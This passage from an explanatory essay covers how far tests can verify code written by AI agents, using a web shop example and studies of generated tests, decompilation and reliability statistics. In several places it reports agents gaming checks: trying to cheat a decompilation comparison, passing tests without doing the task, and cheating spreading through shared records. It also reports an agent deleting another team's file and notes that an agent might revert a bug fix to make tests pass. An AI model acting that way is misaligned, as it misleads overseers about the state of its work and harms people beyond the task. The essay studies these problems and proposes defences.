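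A compiler can pass that check and still mistranslate something its own source code never uses. So the agent also started the whole operating system and typed commands into it. This exposed a fault in an instruction that the startup code needed but no smaller test had used.

The checks also needed review, because the agent made 12 mistakes in them. Some of its improvised commands printed "IDENTICAL" after an earlier step had failed.

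### Rebuilding old games

Decompilation means recreating a program's source code from the compiled program. Matching decompilation, the strict form, requires the new source code to compile to exactly the same bytes as the original. Two identical programs behave the same on every input, whereas an ordinary differential test covers only the inputs somebody tries.

This suits coding agents, which can repeat the check for hours without a person. In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis found that they would try dozens of variations to improve a match. By October 2026, projects to rebuild GoldenEye 007, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Halo had all reached major milestones, according to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*. Volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of these projects, and AI was largely finishing the final part of the work.

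In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, the developer Maurice Heumann (2026) describes starting a project without an exact check. Three agents rebuilt a popular shooting game while a fourth reviewed their work. After a month, they had decompiled about 80% of the game. It started, the menu appeared and maps loaded, so the team believed the quality was great.

The code was readable but "semantically wrong". The agents had invented some logic and left out other logic, treating it as unnecessary. They had also replaced simple settings with a lookup that was orders of magnitude slower.

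Heumann attributes this to the team never having properly defined "correctness". The reviewer could consult the original game, but the team also wanted a modernized version that would run on other systems, so the reviewer did not treat every difference as a bug. When a worker agent left a comment justifying a change, the reviewer tended to accept it without checking the original. A game that starts and loads maps has passed a weak end-to-end test, much like the shop's test that only looks for a confirmation page.

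The team then put off the modernization and built an automatic check that compared each function with the original and returned pass or fail. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 and reports that the agents at first tried to cheat the check. By October, 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched byte for byte. The functions that didn't match may still be correct, because a compiler can turn two equivalent pieces of source code into different bytes. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions and $200,000 or more without them.

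A matching percentage is still a poor measure of a finished game. The website decomp.dev used to publish these percentages to motivate volunteers. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reported that the site's administrator announced in October that it was closing, and complained that AI had turned decompilation into "a hollow numbers game". People were spending tokens just to raise the number, while others raced to release versions that barely worked.

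### Software with no predecessor

A byte-for-byte copy of a game contains every bug in the original. That is acceptable for an archive, but Heumann's team had also wanted to fix bugs and security holes, which would break the exact match.

These cases also don't show that agents can build something new equally well. C compilers and operating systems had existed for decades, and Monperrus points out that the model learned to write them from code that people had published. So the agents had worked examples to learn from and answers to check against. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a review of Carlini's project by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who concluded that rewriting and translating software are becoming jobs for AI, while design matters more.

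Egashira and colleagues tried to measure how well agents can test a program that has no predecessor. They gave agents detailed specifications of 165 programs and asked for a complete test suite for each. The best agent's suites caught only 55.5% of the planted faults, although programs that the same agent wrote from the specifications passed 92% of the reference tests. The researchers had derived the specifications from existing tests, which made them unusually complete, so an ordinary new project would probably be harder to test.

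Giving the agents the original program to run did not improve their suites, even though it could have supplied the right answer for any input. The agents often failed to try the inputs that would expose a particular fault, which are harder to generate than random ones. One specification required a command to accept several files, but one agent's test passed it only one, so it missed a fault that made the program ignore the second file.

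Suppose the shop's owner now asks for loyalty points. No earlier program or conformance suite can show whether a refund should take points back. A property such as "buying something and returning it leaves the points balance unchanged" could be checked on thousands of purchases, but it is correct only if refunds should take points back. The owner has to decide, and could do so by writing a few worked examples before the agent starts, such as one in which a customer with 50 points earns 18 on a €180 purchase, returns it, and has 50 again.

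## Can the agent that writes the code also write its tests?

Working out examples by hand takes time, so the shop's owner may prefer to let the agent write the tests too. The agent can produce dozens in a few minutes, and nearly all of them will pass. But if the agent writes a test by reading the code, the test checks for what the code already does, which may not be what the owner asked for.

Suppose customers can return an order up to and including the 30th day after delivery. The agent writes five lines:

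```
def can_return(days):
    """Accept returns for 30 days."""
    if days < 30:
        return True
    return False
```

The comparison should be `<=`, so the shop refuses anyone who comes back on day 30. The owner now asks for tests. The agent reads the function, sees that its answer changes at 30, and checks both sides of the change:

```
def test_can_return():
    assert can_return(29) is True
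    assert can_return(30) is False
```

The test passes, runs every line, and looks careful because it checks the boundary. But its last line records the bug as the expected behavior, so the test will fail when someone corrects the comparison. A test that passes on faulty code and fails on the corrected code is called a fault-enforcing test.

An agent can also write such a test without copying from the code. If the owner had asked for returns "within 30 days", the agent might have taken "within" to mean "fewer than". It would then have expected `can_return(30)` to be false before writing any code, and both the function and the test would have contained the same misreading.

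### How often generated tests enforce a fault

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured this on 145 pull requests from three Python libraries: SciPy (numerical computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They worked in four steps:

1. They planted 60,780 small faults, such as a changed operator, in and around the functions that the pull requests had modified.
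2. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a language model could write some test that caught it.
3. For each remaining fault, they showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, but never the correct version. The model had up to six turns to write a test that passed and ran the changed lines.
4. They ran each of the 16,416 resulting tests on the faulty code and on the correct code.

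| Class of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The tests enforced the fault at least three times as often as they revealed it. In one SciPy case, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call with the default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test asserting that it should. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error.

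Part of the gap arises because test generators usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code, and rewrite or discard the rest. A fault-revealing test fails on the current code, so an ordinary generator would have thrown away every one in the table. Charoosaei and colleagues kept them to count them. Of the tests an ordinary generator would have kept, 11% to 29% enforced the fault, and the others were weak.

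The researchers suggest that tools should instead report a failing test as a possible bug. That would produce many false alarms. Only about one in eight of the tests that failed on the faulty code had detected the fault, and the rest were wrong. On correct code, every failing test would be a false alarm.

These percentages apply only to code with a fault that the existing tests missed. In the earlier calculation, where the agent gets 90% of changes right and the suite catches 80% of the faulty ones, about 20 changes in 1,000 have such a fault. If the agent writes one test per change, the study's rates imply two or three tests per 1,000 changes that enforce a fault. Agents often write several, which would raise the number.

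The rates could be quite different for real mistakes, because the researchers used artificial faults selected to evade the projects' tests. They also used only one small model, and a stronger one might have flagged a function that rejects its own default settings. The estimates are imprecise too, with a 95% interval of 8% to 26% for SciPy.

Fault-enforcing tests tend to stay in the suite. Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 of them through later pull requests, for a median of four to nine months depending on the project. By the end, 83% to 91% still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others had stopped doing so because someone had rewritten the faulty code, and only seven had begun to detect the fault. The developers' later tests caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases but only 6% to 8% of the cases in the other projects.

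If the owner later fixes the bug in `can_return` by changing `<` to `<=`, the regression suite will report the corrected behavior as a failure. An agent told to make the tests pass may then change `<=` back to `<`, restoring the bug.

### Valid tests that check too little

Weak tests were the most common class in all three projects. A test such as `assert can_return(5) is True` is valid because it passes on a correct program, but it also passes on the faulty one.

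The agents in TestSuiteBench, the benchmark by Egashira and colleagues, work from specifications and never see the code, so they can't copy its faults. Their suites are still much weaker than the programs they write from the same specifications:

| Model | Valid tests | Planted faults caught | Reference tests passed by its programs | Cost per suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
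| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

Almost all the tests written by the best models were valid, so the models had clearly interpreted the specifications correctly. Their suites still missed about half of the faults, partly because each fault broke only one requirement. For 73% of the faults, exactly one reference test failed. To catch every fault, a suite has to check every requirement with the right input.

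Many of the agents' test suites were too small. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain. Claude Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer, but some of its tests checked very little. For example, one program can print a setup script for any of several command shells, and a planted fault made it print the Zsh script when the user had asked for Elvish. Claude's test asked for the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so the Zsh script passed.

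Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they can't verify. The table somewhat exaggerates the difference between building and verifying, because the planted faults were chosen to be hard to notice, while many of the reference tests are probably easy to pass. The programs were not especially good either, since the median reference suite has 679 tests and a program that passes 92.7% of them still fails about 50.

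Combining tests from several models helped only slightly. Claude Opus 5's tests alone caught 54% of the planted faults, and adding the suites from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised this to 59%.

### Fixes that pass generated tests and fail the developers' tests

*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng et al., November 2026), an audit of 33 studies, distinguishes tests that an agent uses while it works from tests it has never seen. Once an agent has revised its code to satisfy a test, passing that test is no longer independent evidence that the code is correct.

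Their main evidence on this point comes from Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, who used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, a model wrote a fix, and the same model wrote a test from the text of the issue. The researchers then ran the developers' withheld tests:

| Model | Fixes that passed the generated test | Of these, failed the withheld tests |
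|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |

They then let each model revise its fix or its test for up to 15 rounds until the two agreed. Another 22 of Claude's fixes passed the generated test, but 14 of them failed the withheld tests. The failure rates rose to 25.5% for Claude and 35.9% for GPT-4o.

One of these fixes was for Django's administration pages, which displayed JSON data with Python's single quotes instead of double quotes. The generated test checked only one ordinary value. The revised fix passed that test by converting values to JSON, but showed the empty-field placeholder whenever the conversion failed. The developers' test includes a value that JSON can't represent and requires the page to show it in its original form.

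The two models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, came out in February 2025 and 2024 respectively, so current models may do better. Unfair withheld tests may also have caused some of the failures, since OpenAI later found many such tests in SWE-bench Verified. Wu and colleagues add that the experiment tested only one way of revising code, and the revisions did produce a few more correct fixes.

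Newer results are similar, however. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests agents on features that change over several stages, using models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5. When an agent finished a stage with its own tests passing, its work passed the hidden tests for the new behavior only 52.7% of the time. The rate was 24.5% if the agent had failed the previous stage. Cuadron and Gupta likewise found that agents' own tests "barely lower the chance of a miss".

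*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents solve more tasks when they write more tests. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks and created new test files for 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created them for 97.6%. Other differences between the models could explain that gap, so the researchers also gave four models prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files. The number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, which could easily be chance.

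One likely reason is that the test files printed values more often than they checked them. The agents used tests mostly to see what the code did. A printed value reveals a bug only if the agent recognizes the value as wrong, and an agent that mistakenly treats day 29 as the last day for returns won't notice that `can_return(30)` should be true.

### What generated tests are still good for

Generated tests take little effort to write, and they run code that nobody would otherwise have tested. If the function is correct, a regression test should record its current behavior. A test that the agent copied from a correct `checkout` function would have caught the later gift card change that charged customers a hundred times too much.

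With the 90% agent and the 80% suite, 98% of the changes that pass the existing suite are correct, and a passing test of correct code can't be fault-enforcing. The shop therefore has good reason to keep generated tests to catch bugs in later changes, but much less reason to treat their first pass as evidence that the new code does what the owner wanted.

### Remedies

The table shows whether four common remedies would expose the day-30 mistake, depending on how the agent came to make it:

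| Remedy | The tester copied the code | The agent misread the request | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| write tests from the specification before the code | yes | no | yes |
| require each new test to fail on the old code | no | no | partly |
| plant faults to measure the tests' strength | no | no | yes |
| have a person approve the expected values | yes | yes | no |

**Writing the tests first.** Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty solutions to short programming tasks and had five models write tests for them. When a model wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, the tests detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% when it saw only the task description. Starting a new conversation didn't help if it included the code, and neither did asking the model to reason step by step or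 verify its own tests.

The tests ran about as many lines of code in both cases, so coverage does not explain the difference. Tests written with the code in view often used inputs that triggered the fault but then expected the wrong answer, as the shop's test does on day 30. Even the better method missed three-quarters of the faults, though the faults were chosen to be hard to expose and most of the models were small.

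The specification also has to come from a source other than the code. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, point out that a description a model generates from buggy code is still derived from that code. If the agent summarized `can_return` as "accepts returns for fewer than 30 days", a second agent that saw only the summary would write the same bad test. The specification must also be detailed. When Egashira and colleagues replaced their specifications of 30 programs with the developers' own documentation, the share of planted faults that GPT-5.6 Sol caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

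A tester that writes its rules from the requirements still benefits from reading the code afterwards. In *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 looked for bugs in 25 applications that agents had built. One version of the tester wrote rules from the requirements before it opened the code, while the other worked from the code alone. The first found 126 bugs with 566 tests, and the second found 113 with 1,384. Only 70 bugs were common to both. In an earlier trial, a tester that had to finalize its rules before seeing the code found fewer bugs than one that used only the code.

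The bugs only the first tester found were mostly wrong calculations and broken workflows, while about half of those only the second found involved badly handled input. In the shop example, a tester working from the requirements would test day 30, while one working from the code might test `can_return(-1)`, which accepts the return of a parcel that hasn't arrived yet. The counts are less certain than they look, because another copy of Claude Opus 5 decided which failures were real bugs, and people checked only 25 of them.

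*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a practical method in which an agent turns the specification into a checklist of features, then turns each item into test cases before any coding starts. The researchers also add any available public tests, because these often cover unusual cases that the documentation leaves out.

**Requiring a new test to fail before the code is changed** suits bug fixes. If a customer complains that a return on day 30 was refused, `assert can_return(30) is True` qualifies because it fails on the current code, while `assert can_return(30) is False` passes and is rejected. For a new feature the rule filters out almost nothing, because any test of a function that doesn't exist yet will fail. Charoosaei and colleagues checked their fault-enforcing tests against the code from before each pull request. In 99.8% of the cases they could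 compare, the earlier code lacked the behavior the test expected, so the rule would have let nearly all of these tests through.

Even for bug fixes, a test that fails on the buggy code can still accept wrong fixes or reject correct ones. Wu and colleagues cite SWEPatchTest, a benchmark of 619 tasks, on which the best setup produced tests that failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix for 59% of tasks. The tests also accepted every correct alternative fix and rejected every wrong one for only 9% of tasks, though this standard is strict because a task fails if even one fix is misclassified. They also cite an experiment in which researchers used generated tests to choose among fixes. About 48% of the fixes they kept were correct, but they had discarded four-fifths of the correct ones.

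**Planting faults** in the code finds weak tests. If the shop's only test is `can_return(5)`, changing `<` to `<=` doesn't change the result, which shows that no test checks the boundary. In the SWE-ABS study, this step exposed wrong fixes that extra tests alone had missed.

But planting faults can't show that a test enforces a fault already in the code, and may even make such a test look good. The agent's test of days 29 and 30 catches most of the simple faults that a tool could plant in `can_return`. One of these changes `<` to `<=`, which corrects the code. The test fails on the corrected code, and that failure counts toward its mutation score.

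Charoosaei and colleagues recommend asking a person to approve the expected values, but neither they nor the other researchers measured how many faults this catches. Some teams already do it. Among the developers interviewed for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), five had people define the tests of behavior for agents to implement, and three reviewed tests that agents had written. Some participants only skimmed each phase before approving it, so a person's approval is not always a careful check.

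The owner is more likely to read a short table than a file of code:

| Days since delivery | Can the customer return the order? |
|---|---|
| 0 | yes |
| 29 | yes |
| 30 | no |
| 31 | no |

Anyone who knows the shop's policy can see the mistake in the third row, whether the agent copied it from the code or misread the request. The owner can check the table in a minute, before the agent writes the function. If the agent later proposes changing an approved value because the code returns a different one, the owner should see that change separately.

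## What does a passing test suite leave unproved?

The four approved rows for the return policy don't show what the shop does on day 17. A test checks only the inputs that somebody chose, and most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *On the reliability of programs* that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show ...".

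Dijkstra's example was the multiplication circuit in his university's computer. It multiplied two 27-bit numbers, so there were $2^{54}$ possible multiplications, and it could do about $2^{14}$ a second. Trying them all would have taken about 30,000 years. A machine that checked a billion a second would finish in about seven months. But current processors multiply 64-bit numbers, and checking all $2^{128}$ pairs at the same speed would take about $10^{22}$ years.

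The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that trying every possible input does prove a function correct, though this is practical only when there are few of them. The shop could do this for `can_return` by checking every day from 0 to 3,650, which takes a fraction of a second. It couldn't test the checkout this way, because a shop with 300 products has more possible baskets than there are atoms in the observable universe, even if no basket contains two of the same product.

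Testers also can't safely assume that software works for inputs between the ones they tried. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that software has no such continuity. The old version of `discount`, with `>` in place of `>=`, was right for baskets of €99.99 and €100.01 but wrong for €100.

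### What 300 clean orders prove

Testing a random sample of real orders can still give an upper limit on how often a program fails. If a share $p$ of real orders would fail, the chance that $n$ independently chosen orders all succeed is $(1-p)^n$, which is 4.9% for $p = 1\%$ and $n = 300$. So if 300 orders all succeed, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of orders would fail. For other large samples with no failures, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly $3/n$.

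A limit of 1% still allows up to 500 wrong orders a month at a shop that takes 50,000. Stricter limits need much larger samples. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) mentions a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands for the safety protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power plant. By the formula above, 99% confidence in that figure takes about 46,000 tests without a failure.

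The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- The sample resembles real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. If the shop samples orders from June, it learns nothing about a voucher that customers use only at Christmas.
- The orders are independent. If all 300 came from one promotion and contained the same product, they would be worth little more than a single test.
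- Somebody can tell whether each order went right. A charge of €1.80 instead of €180 produces no error message.
- The program stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make a program less reliable by any amount, and that only another long run without failures can restore confidence. When an agent changes the checkout, the count starts again.

Most regression suites don't meet the first assumption, so the shop can't apply the formula to 300 handwritten tests. Programmers choose such tests to cover boundaries and old bugs, which often makes them better than random orders at finding faults, but their results can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Replaying last month's 50,000 orders comes closer to a random sample. If all of them pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.006%, provided that next month's customers behave like last month's and the old prices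 were correct.

More testing also brings smaller and smaller gains, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A single shop would probably never see such a fault, but if the program ran constantly on a million devices, each of these faults would cause an error about every two days.

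None of this applies to inputs that an attacker chooses. If only one in ten million random orders triggers a flaw, a test of 300 orders will almost certainly miss it, and so will a test of 50,000. But an attacker who finds the flaw can trigger it with every order.

### Why line coverage is a weak guide to faults

Since no suite can try every input, many teams measure what share of the code their tests run. Suppose the agent writes this function for the shop's gift cards, with all amounts in cents, and one test:

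```
def redeem(card, total):
    used = min(card.balance, total)
    card.balance = card.balance - used
    return total - used

def test_redeem():
    card = GiftCard(balance=5000)
    assert redeem(card, 8000) == 3000
```

A customer with a €50 card and an €80 basket still owes €30, so the test passes. It runs every line of `redeem`, which gives 100% line coverage. The test would also pass, still with 100% coverage, if the function had any of these faults:

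| Fault | Effect on customers | Why the test misses it |
|---|---|---|
| the line that lowers the balance is missing | they can spend the same card forever | it never checks the balance |
| the first line is `used = card.balance` | a €20 basket comes to minus €30 | the mistake makes no difference to an €80 basket |
| nothing checks the card's expiry date | expired cards still work | it never tries an expired card |

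The tests would need a different input or an extra check to expose each of these faults, and line coverage measures neither. It also can't detect missing code, because a check that the agent left out of the code has no lines to count. Branch coverage is stricter, since it measures whether the tests took each `if` both ways, but it adds nothing here because `redeem` has no `if`.

That may be why SWE-ABS exposed so few extra wrong patches by aiming tests at lines that had not run. Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because a suite can't detect a fault in code it never runs. A coverage report is therefore useful for finding gaps, but coverage is a poor target for an agent, which could reach 100% with tests that check nothing.

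### Would the maintainers accept the code?

In the March 2026 study that influenced FrontierCode's grading, METR measured how much passing tests miss. The Decoder names the researchers as Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush. They asked four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written pull requests for three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

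The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub much as they would in their normal work, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. For the main comparison, METR had them review only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and counted the rest as rejected.

Maintainers can disagree about what counts as good code, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

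About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after adjusting for how strict the maintainers were with human code. The maintainers' scores were on average about 24 percentage points below the automated ones after this adjustment (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points before it.

The maintainers could give three main reasons for a rejection:

- The patch did not fix the issue or had bugs of its own.
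- It broke other code.
- Its quality was poor, for instance because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

More tests could in principle catch the first two problems, and running each project's full suite might have caught some of them here. The third is largely outside what tests measure. The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to do the job. Many more of Claude Opus 4's patches had poor quality as their only problem, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on that. GPT-5 wrote much lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

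METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human programmer normally revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style complaints. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the result may not hold for current models.

Other features of the study could have widened or narrowed the gap. The maintainers could not use the projects' automatic checks and might have recognized some of the human patches. But METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so three projects are too few to give a typical figure. METR found signs that the gap was growing by almost 10 points a year, but those signs nearly disappeared when METR counted only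 the best model at each date.

The reasons for the gap matter more to the shop than its size. A patch that works but ignores the project's conventions may be fine for a page the owner plans to replace next month, but it would be less acceptable in the checkout, which agents will keep changing for years.

### What suites often omit

Most test suites mainly check that the program gives the right result to one well-behaved user. The gift card function has several problems that such a suite would miss.

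The first is a security flaw. If someone calls `redeem` with a total of −2000, the smaller of the two numbers is −2000, so the function raises the card's balance from €50 to €70 and returns zero. The shop's pages might not allow a basket worth minus €20, so random orders never contain one, but an attacker can bypass the pages and send the request directly.

A low failure rate offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. The security company Gray Swan measured failure rates in a public contest in November 2026, in which people tried to make 24 AI models break their rules. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 1,000 times against the most resistant model would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The contest tested the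 models rather than code they had written, but the same arithmetic applies to an attacker who sends thousands of strange orders to a web shop.

A passing test suite can also miss concurrency bugs, which appear only when several things happen at once. For example, a customer opens the shop in two browser tabs and pays for a €50 basket in each with the same €50 card. If both requests read the balance before either saves the new one, both succeed, and the customer gets €100 worth of goods. A test that makes one purchase at a time can't catch this, and a test that makes two at once may catch it only when the requests happen to overlap in this way.

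*Is Parallel Programming Hard, And, If So, What Can You Do* (2017), a book about programs that do several things at once, calculates how easily tests can miss an intermittent fault. A fault that appears in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of not appearing in five runs, and catching it with 99% probability takes 44 runs. Confirming with 99% confidence that a repair has reduced the failure rate from 10% to below 1% takes about 460 runs without a failure. The book therefore recommends making tests faster and failures more likely. In the shop example, that could mean adding a short delay between reading the balance and saving it.

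Performance under load depends on the amount of data and the number of users. Suppose the agent looks for duplicate orders by comparing every order with every other. With 100 orders in the test database, that takes about 5,000 comparisons and finishes at once. With 100,000 real orders, it takes about five billion. The results are correct in both cases, so the shop needs a separate test with realistic amounts of data and a time limit.

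Tests also don't show whether code is becoming harder to change. TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality*, an opinion piece by the head of a software company, describes SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extended their own programs as the requirements changed. Redundant or duplicated code increased in 89.8% of the runs, and in 80%, complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already too complex. Human projects that the researchers followed over time stayed comparatively stable. Instructing the agents to write cleaner code improved their initial code, but it then got worse at about the same rate.

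It is less clear how much this harms later work. In BOBA-Bench, agents' own tested code was nearly as good a base for the next request as the developers' code. In SlopCodeBench, cleaner code did not reliably pass more tests. The harm may appear mainly when a person has to read the code, or after many more changes than either benchmark includes.

Finally, the requirements may be wrong. Suppose the owner's 10% discount applies to gift cards too. A customer can buy a €100 card for €90, then spend it on a €111.11 basket that the discount reduces to €100, paying 19% less than the full price. Every test passes because discounts and gift cards both work as the owner asked.

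### Passing the tests without doing the task

The faults discussed so far were accidents, but agents also sometimes satisfy the tests without doing the task. This makes a pass weaker evidence than it was in the earlier calculation, where 20 of every 100 faulty changes got past the suite. If half of the faulty changes were of this kind and always passed, 60 of every 100 would get through, and the chance that a passing change was right would fall from 98% to about 94%.

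Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat. It gives 20 models 25 scenarios each and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%.

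These figures count agents that cross a boundary as well as agents that cheat, so they don't estimate how often an agent will cheat on the shop's tests. One agent that crossed a boundary, for example, was asked to free up space in a shared store and deleted a file another team was using. The figures are also imprecise, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the gap between the best and worst models is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, so the rates could help the shop choose an agent.

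An agent's beliefs about how its work will be checked may also affect whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments in which agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before seeing any work by other agents, 33% cheated. Cheating then spread through shared records of earlier submissions. On a new problem, 70% of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Labeling a cheat as rejected gave little protection, so a team with several agents might do better to remove cheats from the shared record than to leave them there with a warning.

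The usual defense is to withhold some tests from the agent and keep them where it can't edit them. The agent works with the ordinary suite, and a separate system runs the withheld tests after the agent finishes. If an agent's changes nearly always pass the visible tests but often fail the withheld ones, the visible results deserve less trust, whether the cause is cheating or honest mistakes.

Withholding tests has drawbacks. An agent can't learn from a test it never sees, and readable tests did help agents in BOBA-Bench. The withheld tests must also check only behavior that follows from the request, or they will reject good work as unfairly as some benchmarks do. And a withheld test loses much of its value once the agent learns why its code failed. The shop might therefore keep most of its tests visible, withhold perhaps a few dozen, and replace some of the withheld ones now and then.

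Even good withheld tests check only the software, so they could still pass if the agent had deleted another team's file while writing it. To prevent such deletions, the team has to restrict what the agent can access.

### Human review, monitoring and formal proof

Lecture notes from the University of Washington (2014) list other ways to find faults, including code reviews and correctness proofs, and conclude that no single activity can guarantee quality. Three complements to testing would find different problems in the gift card code:

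| Problem | Human review | Monitoring after release | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| a negative basket tops up a card | if the reviewer thinks of it | after someone has exploited it | if a stated property forbids it |
| two tabs spend the same balance | if the reviewer thinks about timing | after the shop has lost money | if the proof covers simultaneous requests |
| the search for duplicates is slow | sometimes | yes | rarely |
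| the code is hard to change | yes | no | no |
| discounts apply twice | if the reviewer questions the rule | if someone studies the accounts | no, unless someone states a limit |

Human review is the only one of the three that deals directly with code quality, and a reviewer can also ask whether the owner wants discounted gift cards. But METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of human patches that their own projects had once merged, so a single reviewer's decision is a noisy measurement. Agents can also produce changes much faster than people can read them. Other models are not yet a good substitute for human reviewers, since the model reviewers in BOBA-Bench did little better than guessing. The shop could reserve human review for changes to payments, refunds and customer data.

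Monitoring after release uses real customers as the sample, which removes the problem of making tests resemble real use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this works for aircraft. Testing before certification might include only 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million. No one could predict from a test program that an aircraft type would complete that many flights without failure. Regulators need enough confidence only for the first six months or so, when few of the aircraft are in service. If nothing fails, that experience gives them confidence for the next six months, with a larger fleet.

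The shop can do the same by giving a new checkout to a small share of its customers. At 50,000 orders a month, 10% of customers would place 300 orders in about two days, but 1% would take 18 days. If the agent changes the checkout every day, even the larger group will place only about 170 orders before the count restarts, which at best puts an upper bound of about 1.8% on the failure rate. Releasing changes to the checkout less often would let each version handle more orders before it is replaced.

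Monitoring needs a test oracle too. A crash alarm would not detect an incorrect €1.80 charge, but a nightly comparison of the payment company's receipts with the orders would. Monitoring also finds a fault only after it has affected somebody. The shop can refund an incorrect charge, but it can't take back leaked customer addresses.

Dijkstra (1972) argued in *The Humble Programmer* that only a convincing proof could significantly raise confidence in a program, and that programmers should develop the proof and the program together. A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program has a stated property for every input, and a computer can check it.

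The gift card function is short enough to show how this works. Let $b$ be the card's balance, $t$ the basket's total and $u = \min(b, t)$ the amount used. The owner might ask for three properties:

1. The new balance, $b - u$, is never negative.
2. The amount still to pay, $t - u$, is never negative.
3. The balance and the amount to pay fall by the same amount.

The first two hold because $u$ is the smaller of $b$ and $t$, so it can't exceed either. The third holds because the code subtracts the same $u$ from both. This short argument covers every possible balance and basket, which no number of tests could do.

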